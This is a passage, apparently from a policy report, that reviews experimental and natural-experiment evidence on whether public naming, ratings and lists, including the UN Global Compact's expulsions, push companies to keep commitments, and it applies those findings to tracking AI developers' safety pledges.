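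The financial threat was hard to measure. Funds that directly tracked the indices held only about $100 million, but investors managing several trillion dollars had licensed the indices, and nobody knew how much of that money would follow them. Some companies may have worried more about how exclusion would affect their reputation than about investors selling their shares.

The experiment also left out 63 companies already under pressure from Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition focused on the biggest emitters. Heeb and Kölbel considered another letter largely irrelevant to them. The most prominent AI developers already receive plenty of public criticism, so they may resemble these companies more than the ones in the experiment. It isn't clear how well the coalition's own pressure works. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2024), a study without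 random assignment, found no evidence that it improved climate disclosure.

### Neighbours as an audience

The clearest effect of exposure on conduct appears in an experiment on voters. Before the August 2006 primary election in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent one of four mailings to about 80,000 of the 180,002 households in their study (*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, 2008). All four urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but they applied different amounts of social pressure. The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted.

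| What the household received | Turnout | Difference from no mailing |
|---|---|---|
| No mailing | 29.7% | n/a |
| Reminder of civic duty | 31.5% | +1.8 points |
| Reminder, and notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | +2.5 points |
| Reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% | +4.8 points |
| Reminder, and the records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% | +8.1 points |

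The last two mailings told voters that an updated record would follow after the election, so those who received the last one could expect their neighbours to learn whether they had voted. That mailing raised turnout by 3.3 percentage points more than the one showing a household only its own record. Part of the difference may have come from seeing how often the neighbours voted. Being observed by researchers who promised confidentiality had little effect, which suggests that people responded mainly to who would see the record.

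Many people who received the mailing with their neighbours' voting records phoned to demand that they never get another. But the 8.1-point effect is an average over everyone who was sent the mailing, including those it annoyed, so resentment did not cancel it out. Gerber and colleagues also saw signs that the effect lasted until the general election that November. It is less clear how long it lasts beyond that, and J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* notes that a presidential contest overshadowed it.

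These voters had made no pledge, and voting takes little effort. In *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015) studied a more burdensome demand, paying overdue taxes. They wrote to 34,334 people with tax debts in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin. The states had already published these people's names, addresses and debts online. The researchers randomly chose which debtors would have some of their neighbours told about the list as well.

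Among people who owed between $250 and $2,273, this extra exposure made them 2.1 percentage points more likely to pay within ten weeks, about a fifth of the average payment rate. Among people with larger debts, up to almost $150,000, it had no detectable effect. Perez-Truglia and Troiano conclude that people will pay only so much to protect their reputation among neighbours. Likewise, a company might be willing to publish a document to get off a list, but not to delay a valuable product.

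That conclusion is plausible, but debt size was not randomly assigned. Kansas listed only debts above $2,500 and Wisconsin only those above $5,000, so nearly all the small debtors must have lived in Kentucky. Differences between the states could explain some of the gap between small and large debts.

Some letters also spelled out the financial penalties for not paying. This raised payment by 0.7 points on average and worked about equally well for small and large debts, probably because the penalties grew with the debt, while embarrassment in front of neighbours probably did not. For AI pledges, this suggests that naming must be combined with penalties that rise with the stakes to hold companies to their most expensive promises.

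The letters also varied in how much they listed neighbouring debtors as owing. Debtors who saw larger debts were no less likely to pay, which slightly eases the worry that a long list of holdouts will reassure the companies on it. But this tested the size of other people's debts, and a company may care more about how many competitors are also missing from a pledge.

All of these debtors had already ignored official demands, those in Kentucky for an average of 2.7 years. People who were easily persuaded by the prospect of being listed had probably paid earlier and so never entered the experiment. The experiment therefore cannot measure how well the lists deter people from falling behind. Mistral is long past its Seoul deadline, so it is more like these debtors than like a company approaching a deadline.

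Applying these results to companies is a large extrapolation. A voter who stays at home may have to face the neighbours, and can avoid the embarrassment with a short trip to the polling station. An embarrassed executive may need agreement from lawyers, engineers and the board before anything changes. But companies also employ people to watch their reputation. The experiments on voters and debtors show that exposure can cause people to act, but they don't establish how large the effect would be on an AI developer.

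### Personal promises

A pledge might also work without outside pressure, if people like to keep their word. In *Commitment and Behavior Change*, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) pooled environmental studies in which researchers asked people to commit to some behaviour, and concluded that commitments change behaviour in the short and long term. The effect was clearest against control groups, so a pledge may have less of an advantage over other kinds of encouragement. *Energy Saving in Office Buildings* adds that, in the same pooled results, commitments worked especially well when combined with other strategies.

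Other reviews found weaker effects. *Norms, prices, and commitment* reports that pledges and goals have had very limited success in field experiments on saving energy, though results for environmental behaviour in general are slightly better. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*, pooled trials with more than three million observations. The average effect was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and they found no evidence that it lasted after the intervention ended. The trials tested many methods besides pledges, so the result doesn't directly contradict Lokhorst and colleagues, but it gives a reason to doubt that a promise made once will keep influencing people for years.

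*Patient Commitment to Health (PACT-Health) in the Heart Failure Population* lists studies in which public promises by individuals increased recycling and voting and reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. It also reports that public commitment motivates people better than education does. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because a private promise might also have worked better than education. To measure that effect, researchers would need to have people make the same promise and vary only who hears it.

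One explanation for why personal pledges work, described in *Energy Saving in Office Buildings*, is that people who believe they freely chose to commit infer that the goal must matter to them and act accordingly. This is a problem for campaigners, because someone who signs only to escape a list of holdouts has little reason to draw that inference. Another problem is that the executive who signs a company's pledge may not be the one who later decides whether to launch a model, and may have left by then.

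### Whom criticism hurts

Naming may also work indirectly, by changing public opinion. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this in a survey experiment with 2,884 American adults. Participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Tingley and Tomz randomly assigned them to read that the government then did nothing, passed laws to cut emissions by 5%, or kept the pledge in full. They also randomized whether participants read that many other countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

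| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a token 5% cut in emissions earned the government most of the available approval, and keeping its whole promise added only nine points. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, keeping the whole promise added around thirty points.

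Criticism also reduced the gain from a small first step. Moving from no action to a 5% cut gained 47 points without criticism, but only 26 when other countries condemned both choices. Criticism therefore gave governments more reason to make the full cut if they could manage it, but less reason to start if they would never go beyond 5%. Campaigners who attack an AI company for a thin safety framework as harshly as for having none similarly risk giving companies less reason to adopt one.

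These results suggest that criticism reduces support more for laggards than for those who do nothing, since hardly anyone approved of inaction in the first place. But every participant already knew what the government had done. Few people know which AI companies have signed a pledge or published a framework, so naming a holdout may damage it by informing people that it hasn't, even if the condemnation itself has no effect.

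Tingley and Tomz measured opinions about an imaginary government, not the behavior of a real one. A government can lose votes if the public disapproves of it, but an AI company may lose little. Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval more among Democrats (24 points) than among Republicans (15 points).

In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, the loss of approval for a government that had cut emissions by 5% fell from 22 points to 8 when it agreed with its critics, apologised and said it would work to reduce emissions in future. Telling other countries to mind their own business did little to help. A company that misses a deadline might also win back much of its lost goodwill by apologising and making a new promise. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept this indefinitely. A tracker that keeps the original deadline beside each new one would at least make repeated delays easy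 to see.

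## What companies did after being rated or publicised

Researchers can rarely choose at random which companies face public criticism, but raters and regulators sometimes create similar conditions by accident. A rater may add hundreds of companies to its list because of their size, or an agency may publicise every fine above a round number. Companies that behave much alike then receive very different amounts of attention, and researchers can compare what they do next. This kind of *natural experiment* is weaker than a randomised one because researchers have to argue that the groups were alike beforehand. But the subjects are real companies, and researchers can measure pollution or workplace safety as well as promises.

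### A rater extends its list

KLD Research & Analytics rated American companies' social and environmental conduct for investors. In 2001 it extended its ratings to the thousand largest companies on the US stock market, and in 2003 to the next two thousand. The added companies had not asked to be rated, and KLD had not chosen them for their environmental records. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to study how companies react to a bad rating.

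The companies had some financial reason to care about their ratings. According to an earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007), funds based on KLD's ratings held more than $10 billion. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over its labour and environmental practices in developing countries, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares.

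KLD checked each company for seven environmental strengths, such as recycling, and seven concerns, such as hazardous waste. Chatterji and Toffel called a company's first rating poor if it contained at least one concern and no strengths. They followed 653 companies from 1999 to 2004 and compared how each company changed after its first rating with how unrated companies changed over the same years. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all companies equally, such as a new federal rule.

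Poorly rated companies cut their toxic emissions by about 47% (0.64 log points) relative to unrated companies, and by more than companies with better ratings did. The number of penalties poorly rated companies received under nine federal environmental laws fell by about 43% relative to unrated companies.

The 47% figure should be treated with some caution because Chatterji and Toffel took the logarithm of each company's emissions in pounds plus one, which gives great weight to companies that drop to zero. A fall from 10,000 pounds to zero counts as 9.2 log points. If one poorly rated company in fourteen had done that and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by about as much as it did. Factories only have to report a chemical if they use more than a threshold amount, so a company can report zero while still emitting a little. The penalties don't have this problem, so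 they are useful supporting evidence.

### Cheap improvements and strict regulators

Nearly all of the response came from companies that polluted heavily for their industry. Among companies with above-median emissions per dollar of revenue before the ratings began, a poor rating was associated with a reduction in emissions of 0.74 log points (about 52%) relative to similar unrated companies. In the cleaner half, Chatterji and Toffel found no detectable difference between poorly rated and unrated companies.

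They attribute this to cost. A company with outdated practices can often copy what its competitors already do, while one that already pollutes little may need expensive new technology to cut pollution further. Sharkey and Bromley give examples of cheap early steps. One electronics company cut its lead emissions by changing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18. A chemicals company had shift supervisors walk round every four hours looking for leaks.

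Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated*, a summary of the published study, reports that companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve once rated. According to the published study, these companies expect to benefit more from improving. For example, a chemical manufacturer that inspectors visit often probably has more to gain from a better environmental record than a company they seldom visit.

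If the pattern carries over to AI companies, a first bad grade should prompt more change than later ones, mostly in things the company can fix without disrupting its plans.

### Unrated companies with rated competitors

A scorecard might also influence companies it leaves out. They may copy competitors that are cleaning up, or expect to be rated eventually. Sharkey and Bromley tested this with KLD's expansion, using 252 companies between 2000 and 2004. They identified each company's competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual filings, then calculated what share of those competitors KLD had rated.

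Rated companies cut their emissions more when KLD had rated more of their competitors. Unrated companies did not respond on average, but those in heavily regulated industries, such as chemicals, paper and oil refining, also polluted less as KLD rated more of their competitors.

Companies with poor ratings responded detectably to having more rated competitors only where regulation was heavy or competition was strong. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that policymakers should use ratings alongside regulation and competition rather than rely on ratings to replace them.

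The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Across the whole sample, each extra percentage point in the share of competitors rated was associated with a 6.6% drop in emissions. At that rate, ten extra points would halve a company's pollution, which is a large effect to attribute to ratings of its competitors. KLD also added larger companies first rather than choosing at random. Sharkey and Bromley adjusted for the size of competitors, but other differences may remain.

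Sharkey and Bromley found that companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings reduced their emissions relative to unrated ones by at least as much as companies with poor ratings did, which fits badly with the idea that companies improved out of shame. Perhaps being watched matters as much as being criticised. But something else may have affected emissions in 2001 and 2003, when KLD added companies. Sharkey and Bromley could adjust only for a steady trend over time, because separate adjustments for each year overlapped too much with the expansion. Chatterji and Toffel did adjust for each year, so their finding that poor ratings had the larger effect probably deserves more weight.

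### A press release and the plants nearby

The most convincing natural experiment concerns workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal safety law in American workplaces but inspects fewer than one in a hundred of them each year. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly.

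A plant with $41,000 in penalties is more likely to end up in the local newspaper than one with $39,000, though it has probably not behaved much worse. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference in coverage to measure how publicity affects other workplaces. Their managers might read stories like one from April 2009, just before the national rule. OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the same day *The Gainesville Times* ran a story that listed faults such as missing guardrails.

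Johnson looked at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of a fined plant, and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection where the fine had been just above the cutoff for a press release than where it had been just below. Regional offices did not apply the cutoff strictly, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3 without a press release.

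The effect was smaller over wider areas:

| Distance from the publicised plant | Fewer violations per inspection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

Johnson's 73% estimate has a wide margin of error, from a reduction of about a fifth to the elimination of nearly all violations. But the effect showed no clear sign of fading over the three years, and serious injuries also fell.

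Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a 2017 draft with the same 73% effect, Johnson conservatively estimated the number at 40 or more. Press releases look efficient on either figure, but the exact number of inspections equivalent to one press release depends on the assumptions used.

Johnson's main clue to why neighbouring workplaces responded is the strength of trade unions. Within 10 kilometres of a publicised plant, violations fell by about 1.8 per inspection in counties with many unionised workplaces, but did not fall in counties with few. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety because workers could otherwise use the bad publicity to demand higher pay or safer conditions. Customers can also put pressure on companies. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier one week after an OSHA press release about it, according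 to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

Managers may also have feared inspectors more than newspapers, since a press release reminds them that OSHA hands out large fines. Johnson checked whether they were learning what inspectors look for. Violations of the rules mentioned in the press release and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. The mentioned rules had fewer violations to begin with, so their proportional drop was larger (25% against 15%), and managers may have learned a little. The union result doesn't show whether managers feared inspectors or publicity more, because workers can complain to OSHA and bring on an inspection, and a strong union probably makes that easier.

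In earlier research that Johnson cites, violations fell across the whole state when environmental inspectors fined a company, but inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on other companies.

There is less evidence about the publicised plants themselves. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that they improved too. Plants just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections. But once Johnson left out inspections triggered by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance. Publicity may change who complains, so the smaller figure is the fairer comparison, although it is based on only 254 inspections.

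AI campaigners can't simply copy OSHA, which names companies that have broken the law after inspecting them. Thousands of similar workplaces can treat each case as a warning, whereas a list of AI holdouts may already contain most of the companies it is meant to influence. The closest equivalent might be to publicise the first signatory to fall behind on a pledge while the others still have time to deliver.

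### Companies that gave less after praise

One of KLD's first ratings, which covered charity in the early 1990s, had a less welcome effect. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave away at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits, and hoped that other companies would give more to earn the label. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos found that companies rated as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, while companies without the label did not respond. They summarise their study in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

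Lewis and Carlos offer two explanations for why highly rated companies gave less. In the early 1990s the prevailing view was that managers should maximise returns to shareholders, and a company known for generosity seemed to be wasting their money. Managers may also have disliked the extra scrutiny that comes with a high rating. Investors and analysts marked down companies with favourable ratings only after those companies had begun to give less, so Lewis and Carlos infer that managers expected this reaction.

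On average, giving fell to roughly the level KLD required, which suggests another possible explanation for the cut. A manager who had been giving 2% may have learned from the rating that 1.5% was enough to count as generous, and saved the difference. A grade with several levels would reduce this temptation, because a company that cut its giving could drop from excellent to adequate.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If investors punish companies for looking virtuous, a rater can do little except wait for attitudes to change. Carlos thinks they might, and says in Allen's *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing* that ratings can start a debate and look more useful a couple of decades later. AI developers release new models every few months, so campaigners may not want to wait that long. A developer with a high safety grade might react like the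 generous companies if its investors think caution will make it lose to competitors.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Critics of ratings can object that a company with a terrible rating may simply have had a terrible year, and that its next year will probably be better whether or not anyone rates it. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It is a particular problem in research on naming because campaigners and raters pick out companies at their worst.

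Chatterji and Toffel's comparisons partly control for regression to the mean. They compared dirty companies that KLD had rated poorly with dirty companies that it had never rated. Both groups were selected for high emissions in 1999 and 2000, so both should have drifted back towards normal. They also found that emissions per dollar of sales were changing at similar rates across the groups before the ratings began. Trends in penalties matched only after they removed seven unusual companies.

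But those earlier trends cover only one year-on-year change. KLD's concerns also included trouble with regulators, so companies with unusually many recent penalties were more likely to get a poor rating. Some of the 43% drop in penalties could therefore be a return to normal. An exact comparison with unrated companies is impossible because nobody knows which of them KLD would have rated poorly.

Regression to the mean is much less of a threat to Johnson's results. Plants just above and just below the cutoff had similarly bad inspections, and Johnson found no clear difference between them in earlier violations, earlier inspections or union presence. The main finding also concerns neighbouring workplaces, which OSHA had not singled out. Lewis and Carlos had to rule out the possibility that a company might earn a generous rating in one unusually generous year and then return to its usual level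 of giving. They found that the companies KLD praised had given more than the rest for many years beforehand.

A company could also lower its reported pollution by moving it elsewhere. Chatterji and Toffel added up emissions from all of a company's American subsidiaries, so it could not improve its total by shifting production from Ohio to Texas. They counted waste that a company transferred elsewhere as well as what it released, and adjusted for the number of factories it owned, in case it had sold the dirty ones. These methods would not detect a company that moved a dirty process abroad or bought the same parts from a foreign supplier. The total also does not account for toxicity, so a company that replaced two pounds of a mild chemical with one pound of a dangerous one would appear to have halved its emissions.

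Companies report their own emissions to the government, so they might have changed the numbers instead of the pollution. The fall in penalties is some reassurance, because regulators decide on those. Sharkey and Bromley also tested whether reported improvements were smaller in states where inspectors visited more often, since companies that were lying should have lied less there. The improvements were no smaller in those states.

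This test is sensible but rough, because it used inspection rates from 2009 for emissions between 2000 and 2004 and classified each company by the state of its headquarters, although its factories might have been elsewhere. Sharkey and Bromley accept that some misreporting must have occurred. Johnson's study avoids this problem because inspectors counted the violations themselves. Most AI scorecards are more vulnerable to misreporting than any of these studies, because companies face no legal penalty for giving them misleading answers.

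### Choosing the most flattering score

KLD had unusual authority. Chatterji and Toffel quote a description of its ratings as "the de facto research standard", and a company that KLD rated poorly had few equally respected raters to turn to. Investors now have many sources of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, and the raters often disagree.

*Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, measured how closely six major raters agreed. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Over half of the disagreement arose because raters judged the same topic by different evidence. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Most of the rest arose because raters covered different topics, and very little because they gave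 topics different weights. A rater's general impression of a company also seemed to influence the company's scores on particular topics.

Disagreement on that scale lets many companies choose a flattering rating to publicise. Suppose three raters each score every company, their scores follow a bell curve, and each pair has a correlation of 0.54. About 74% of companies will then be in the top half of at least one rating, compared with 50% if the raters agreed perfectly. Such a company can put the good score in its annual report and leave out the other two, and few readers will look them up. This weakens the threat of a bad rating. Managers who want to improve also get conflicting advice about what to fix.

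Sharkey and Bromley cite research in which KLD's ratings of concerns reflected companies' actual environmental performance more accurately than its ratings of strengths did. If other raters have the same weakness, the praise companies like to quote is less informative than the criticism they leave out.

When raters disagree, publishing the answer to each question, with the evidence, beside the overall grade would help more than having them all adopt one method. They could easily agree on a bad measure, and some of their disagreement reflects real differences over what matters. With the separate answers, readers could see whether two raters disagree about the facts or only about how to judge them. For example, two raters might give Mistral different overall grades, but neither could credit it with a safety framework it had not published.

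Raters agree most easily about whether a document exists. If campaigners name companies only for indisputable failings, they will mostly be enforcing compliance on paper.

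## The UN Global Compact: joining, reporting and expulsion

The UN Global Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, announced it in 1999, and it opened the following year. More than 20,000 companies now belong, according to Consultancy.eu's *Submitting the Communication on Progress to the UNGC* (2026). Since the mid-2000s the Compact has published the names of members that fail to report on their progress, so its record of naming companies is much longer than that of any AI pledge.

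To join, a company must have its chief executive sign a letter endorsing the principles. It must then submit a yearly report called a Communication on Progress. The UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025) requires a standard statement of support from a top executive, plus either a completed questionnaire or the company's own sustainability report. The questionnaire has 66 questions, and the Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* page says there is "no scoring or ranking". The Compact posts the reports on its website but doesn't check them. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* says the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor what its members do.

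The founders intended this design. John Ruggie, who did much of the thinking behind the Compact, described its core as a "learning forum" in which good practices would drive out bad ones through dialogue and competition. Georg Kell, who ran it for many years, said in 2010 that it kept the entry barrier low so companies with serious problems could join and improve. If they were right, members should behave better even though nobody inspects them.

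### Five months' warning

The reporting rule is strict by comparison. The UN Global Compact's *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide* sets 31 July 2026 as the deadline for this year's report. On 1 August the Compact marked members that had missed it as "non-communicating" on their public profiles. They can remove the label by reporting before the end of December. On 1 January 2027 the Compact will expel the rest and publish their names. New members first report in the calendar year after they join, so a company that joined in January 2025 could go almost two years without reporting before it was expelled.

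Earlier rules were looser, and the Compact was slow to use them. It introduced sanctions in 2004, and in October 2006 it took 335 companies off its main list and called them "inactive" after they missed two deadlines in a row. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *335 Companies Delisted as Part of Quality Drive* shows that they included Air India, Sinopec, Haier and FC Barcelona. Under the rules that CSRwire described in 2008, a company became non-communicating after one missed deadline and inactive after two, and the Compact removed it after a further year. The Compact first removed companies under this policy in January 2008, when 394 lost their membership. At first, a new member could go four years without reporting before the Compact expelled it, but changes in 2009 cut this to two.

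Rejoining has also become harder. According to the UN Global Compact (2014), an expelled company could reapply with a new letter from its chief executive. It now also has to submit a report, which the Compact does not publish.

Many members still miss the deadline. The UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* list had 5,014 names soon after 31 July 2026, roughly a quarter of the membership. A later version had 4,694, probably because some companies had reported late. The final count will depend on how many more report by the end of December.

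### Who gets expelled

Between 2005 and February 2012, the Compact expelled 3,123 companies for failing to report, leaving about 7,000 business members (UN Global Compact, 2012). It expelled another 657 in 2014. The 372 expelled in the second half of that year were 10% of the members due to report in those months, up from 2% a year earlier (UN Global Compact, 2015). In *The delisting dilemma*, Larsen (2015) counted over 13,000 companies that had joined by the end of 2014, of which only 8,300 were still active.

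The pace of expulsions then increased. *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* (Rasche, 2015) reports that the Compact gained 1,072 participants and expelled 984 companies between January and October 2015. The most recent total on the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page is 20,671, with entries running to at least May 2026. This total is not directly comparable with the 3,123 because it includes charities, universities and other non-business members, as well as removals on other grounds, such as unpaid fees. The January 2025 round seems to have been especially large, as the total rose from 16,113 before it to 19,165 afterwards.

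These numbers are evidence that the Compact carries out its threat, but not that the threat works, since a perfect deterrent would produce no expulsions. Expulsions also raise the reporting rate by removing members that don't report, so a high rate would be expected in the Compact's Indian network, where 95.8% of members submitted their reports (UN GCNI, 2026). A better sign that companies value membership is that 21 former members rejoined in India in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31 new ones.

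Most of the companies that leave are small. *Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (Rasche and colleagues, 2020) analysed all 15,853 businesses that were active members or had been delisted between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Companies were less likely to leave if their country had a local Compact network.

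They also found that early joiners were less likely to leave than late ones. *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United Nations Global Compact*, a 2018 draft covering the same number of companies, reported the opposite, so this result deserves less weight. Early joiners have had more years to be expelled, so the answer may depend on how researchers adjust for time.

Rasche suggests that small companies either lack the staff to write a report or see little benefit in a UN connection when most of their relationships are local. Being named probably does them little harm for the same reason. A fifty-person packaging company whose customers have never heard of the Compact can ignore the label. Better-known companies have more to lose, and most of the AI developers that have signed safety pledges are well known.

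Knudsen (2011), in *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact*, found that, after accounting for company size and sector, the Compact expelled fewer companies from countries with well-functioning public institutions and, to a lesser extent, from countries whose companies invest heavily abroad. Companies that already file reports for a competent regulator may find one more report easy, or they may have investors and journalists at home who would notice if it were missing. On either explanation, naming works best where other institutions already function well, much as Sharkey and Bromley found that ratings had more effect on companies under heavy regulation.

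The Compact does not always publicise its expulsions. In November 2016 it removed more than 2,300 non-business members, over 40% of the total, for not reporting. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, complained that its news pages had still not mentioned the removals about three weeks later. Few people will come across a name in a database of thousands unless they are looking for it.

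### What the label costs a listed company

Amer (2018), in *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, tested whether investors notice, using an *event study*. This method compares a company's share price around a piece of news with what the price would probably have been without the news.

Researchers usually begin by measuring how a company's shares have moved with the whole market in the past. That gives an expected return for each day:

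expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's usual daily drift and *b* measures how strongly the share responds to the market. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%. The share's expected return is then 0.6%, so if it falls by 0.4%, its abnormal return is −1.0%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and then average the totals across companies, so that unrelated good and bad news should mostly cancel out.

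Amer found an average abnormal return of −1.6% over the five trading days around a company's listing as non-communicating. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $80 million in market value, far more than the cost of filling in a questionnaire.

The size of that gap is a reason for caution. Hardly any large company would forget the form if its managers knew that missing it would cost shareholders $80 million, so perhaps they don't know. Investors may also mark a company down because they treat the missed report as a sign of disorganisation or hidden trouble. Or the missed report and the loss may share a cause. A company in the middle of a merger or a financial crisis might miss its report and lose market value in the same week, even if no investor looked at the Compact's website.

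The effect could also be due to chance, because most expelled members are small companies without publicly traded shares, which limits how many an event study can include. If a typical share moves by about 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, it will move by about 4.5% over five days (2% × √5). With 30 companies, the average would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, as large as the effect. With 200 companies, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and a fall of 1.6% would be hard to attribute to chance.

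Related research makes it plausible that investors reacted. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that American companies' shares fell on news of environmentally irresponsible behaviour. Borisova and Rockinger (2016), in *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles*, studied news of companies breaching the Compact's principles. Share prices fell on the day of the announcement, but the loss lasted only for breaches with heavier legal or economic consequences, such as pollution and bribery. They found no pronounced lasting effect for child labour, forced labour or discrimination. It would be odd if investors punished a late report for longer than forced labour, so the drop that Amer measured may well have been temporary.

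The result is still useful for anyone tracking AI pledges, because it concerns laggards and a factual label. It gives some reason to think that simply stating that a company has not delivered a promised document can harm the company, even without a grade or criticism. But only companies that joined face this harm.

### What members changed

Critics of the Compact accuse its members of "bluewashing", or using their link to the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract from poor conduct. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this on 2,950 publicly traded American companies between 2000 and 2010, of which only 42 were members.

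To measure conduct, they used KLD's ratings, which Chatterji and Toffel also studied, and kept the strengths and concerns separate. A company can often earn a strength cheaply. It could get credit for clean energy partly by acknowledging that climate change affects its operations, and for pollution prevention by having a programme, even an ineffective one. Concerns, such as substantial emissions or major controversies over labour in the supply chain, usually cost much more to fix. The division is imperfect, but it fits the finding that KLD's concerns reflect real environmental performance better than its strengths do.

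Berliner and Prakash compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. They repeated the comparison with a smaller set of 246 companies, matching each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, and then matched again within the same broad sector. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' ratings vary. A rise in concerns means worse conduct.

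| Members compared with | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Non-members of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar non-members in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |

In KLD's own units, the first row amounts to about 1.1 extra strengths and half an extra concern per member. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Members adopted more of the policies and programmes that look good, and all but four of the 42 kept up with their reports well enough to avoid expulsion from the Compact, while their more serious problems grew relative to everyone else's.

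We can't conclude from this that joining made companies behave worse. The increase in concerns halves as the comparison becomes closer, and in the last row it is barely distinguishable from zero. Members already had more concerns than other companies before they joined, and Berliner and Prakash take this as a sign that some joined to repair their reputations. A company that joins because it expects a scandal will look worse afterwards whatever the Compact does, and matching on size and profits doesn't remove that problem.

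Members may also attract more scrutiny. Berliner and Prakash checked and found that raters seemed to look harder at members' strengths but not at their concerns. But the check could adjust only for differences between sectors, not for fixed differences between individual companies. The safer conclusion is that these 42 companies showed no improvement on the costly measures. Much of the study period predates the tighter reporting rules of 2009.

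Several studies that report benefits from membership measured something closer to compliance on paper. Berliner and Prakash describe one by Bernhagen and Mitchell, who found that among the world's two thousand largest companies, members were more likely to have a human rights policy. Another, by Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz, found that among twenty large car makers and utilities, members were more likely to publish sustainability reports to a recognised standard. Neither study addressed the possibility that companies that already had such policies and reports were more inclined to join.

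*Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (Li and Wu, 2020) provides the best evidence that joining the Compact has a real effect. Li and Wu used the data provider RepRisk's records of harmful incidents at companies around the world from 2007 to 2015. Privately held companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining, while publicly traded companies did not. Li and Wu concluded that the gap was not explained by better-behaved private companies choosing to join or by differences in how the media covered the two groups.

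This is compatible with Berliner and Prakash's result, since their sample contained only publicly traded companies. Li and Wu attribute the difference to conflicts between shareholders, who bear the cost of better conduct, and other people who benefit from it. In *Private companies embrace corporate responsibility* (2017), a summary from the University of Michigan, Li adds that listed companies with well-known consumer brands were an exception and performed better, probably because customers could punish them. Companies that sold to other businesses did more greenwashing.

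If the same holds for AI, a signature from a privately controlled developer may be worth more than one from a listed competitor. This inference is tentative because an owner who cares about safety can change their mind, and private developers still need outside investors.

Membership may also make companies more willing to respond to allegations. Thrall (2021) studied how the world's largest multinationals respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, asks them to reply publicly to an allegation of abuse. Compact members were significantly more likely to reply than non-members, and they often cited their UN membership even when it had no bearing on the allegation. A reply takes little effort and may be evasive, but it gives critics a statement to check. AI campaigners could similarly ask each signatory a specific question and publish the answers, along with the names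 of those that gave none.

### Misconduct, and companies that never joined

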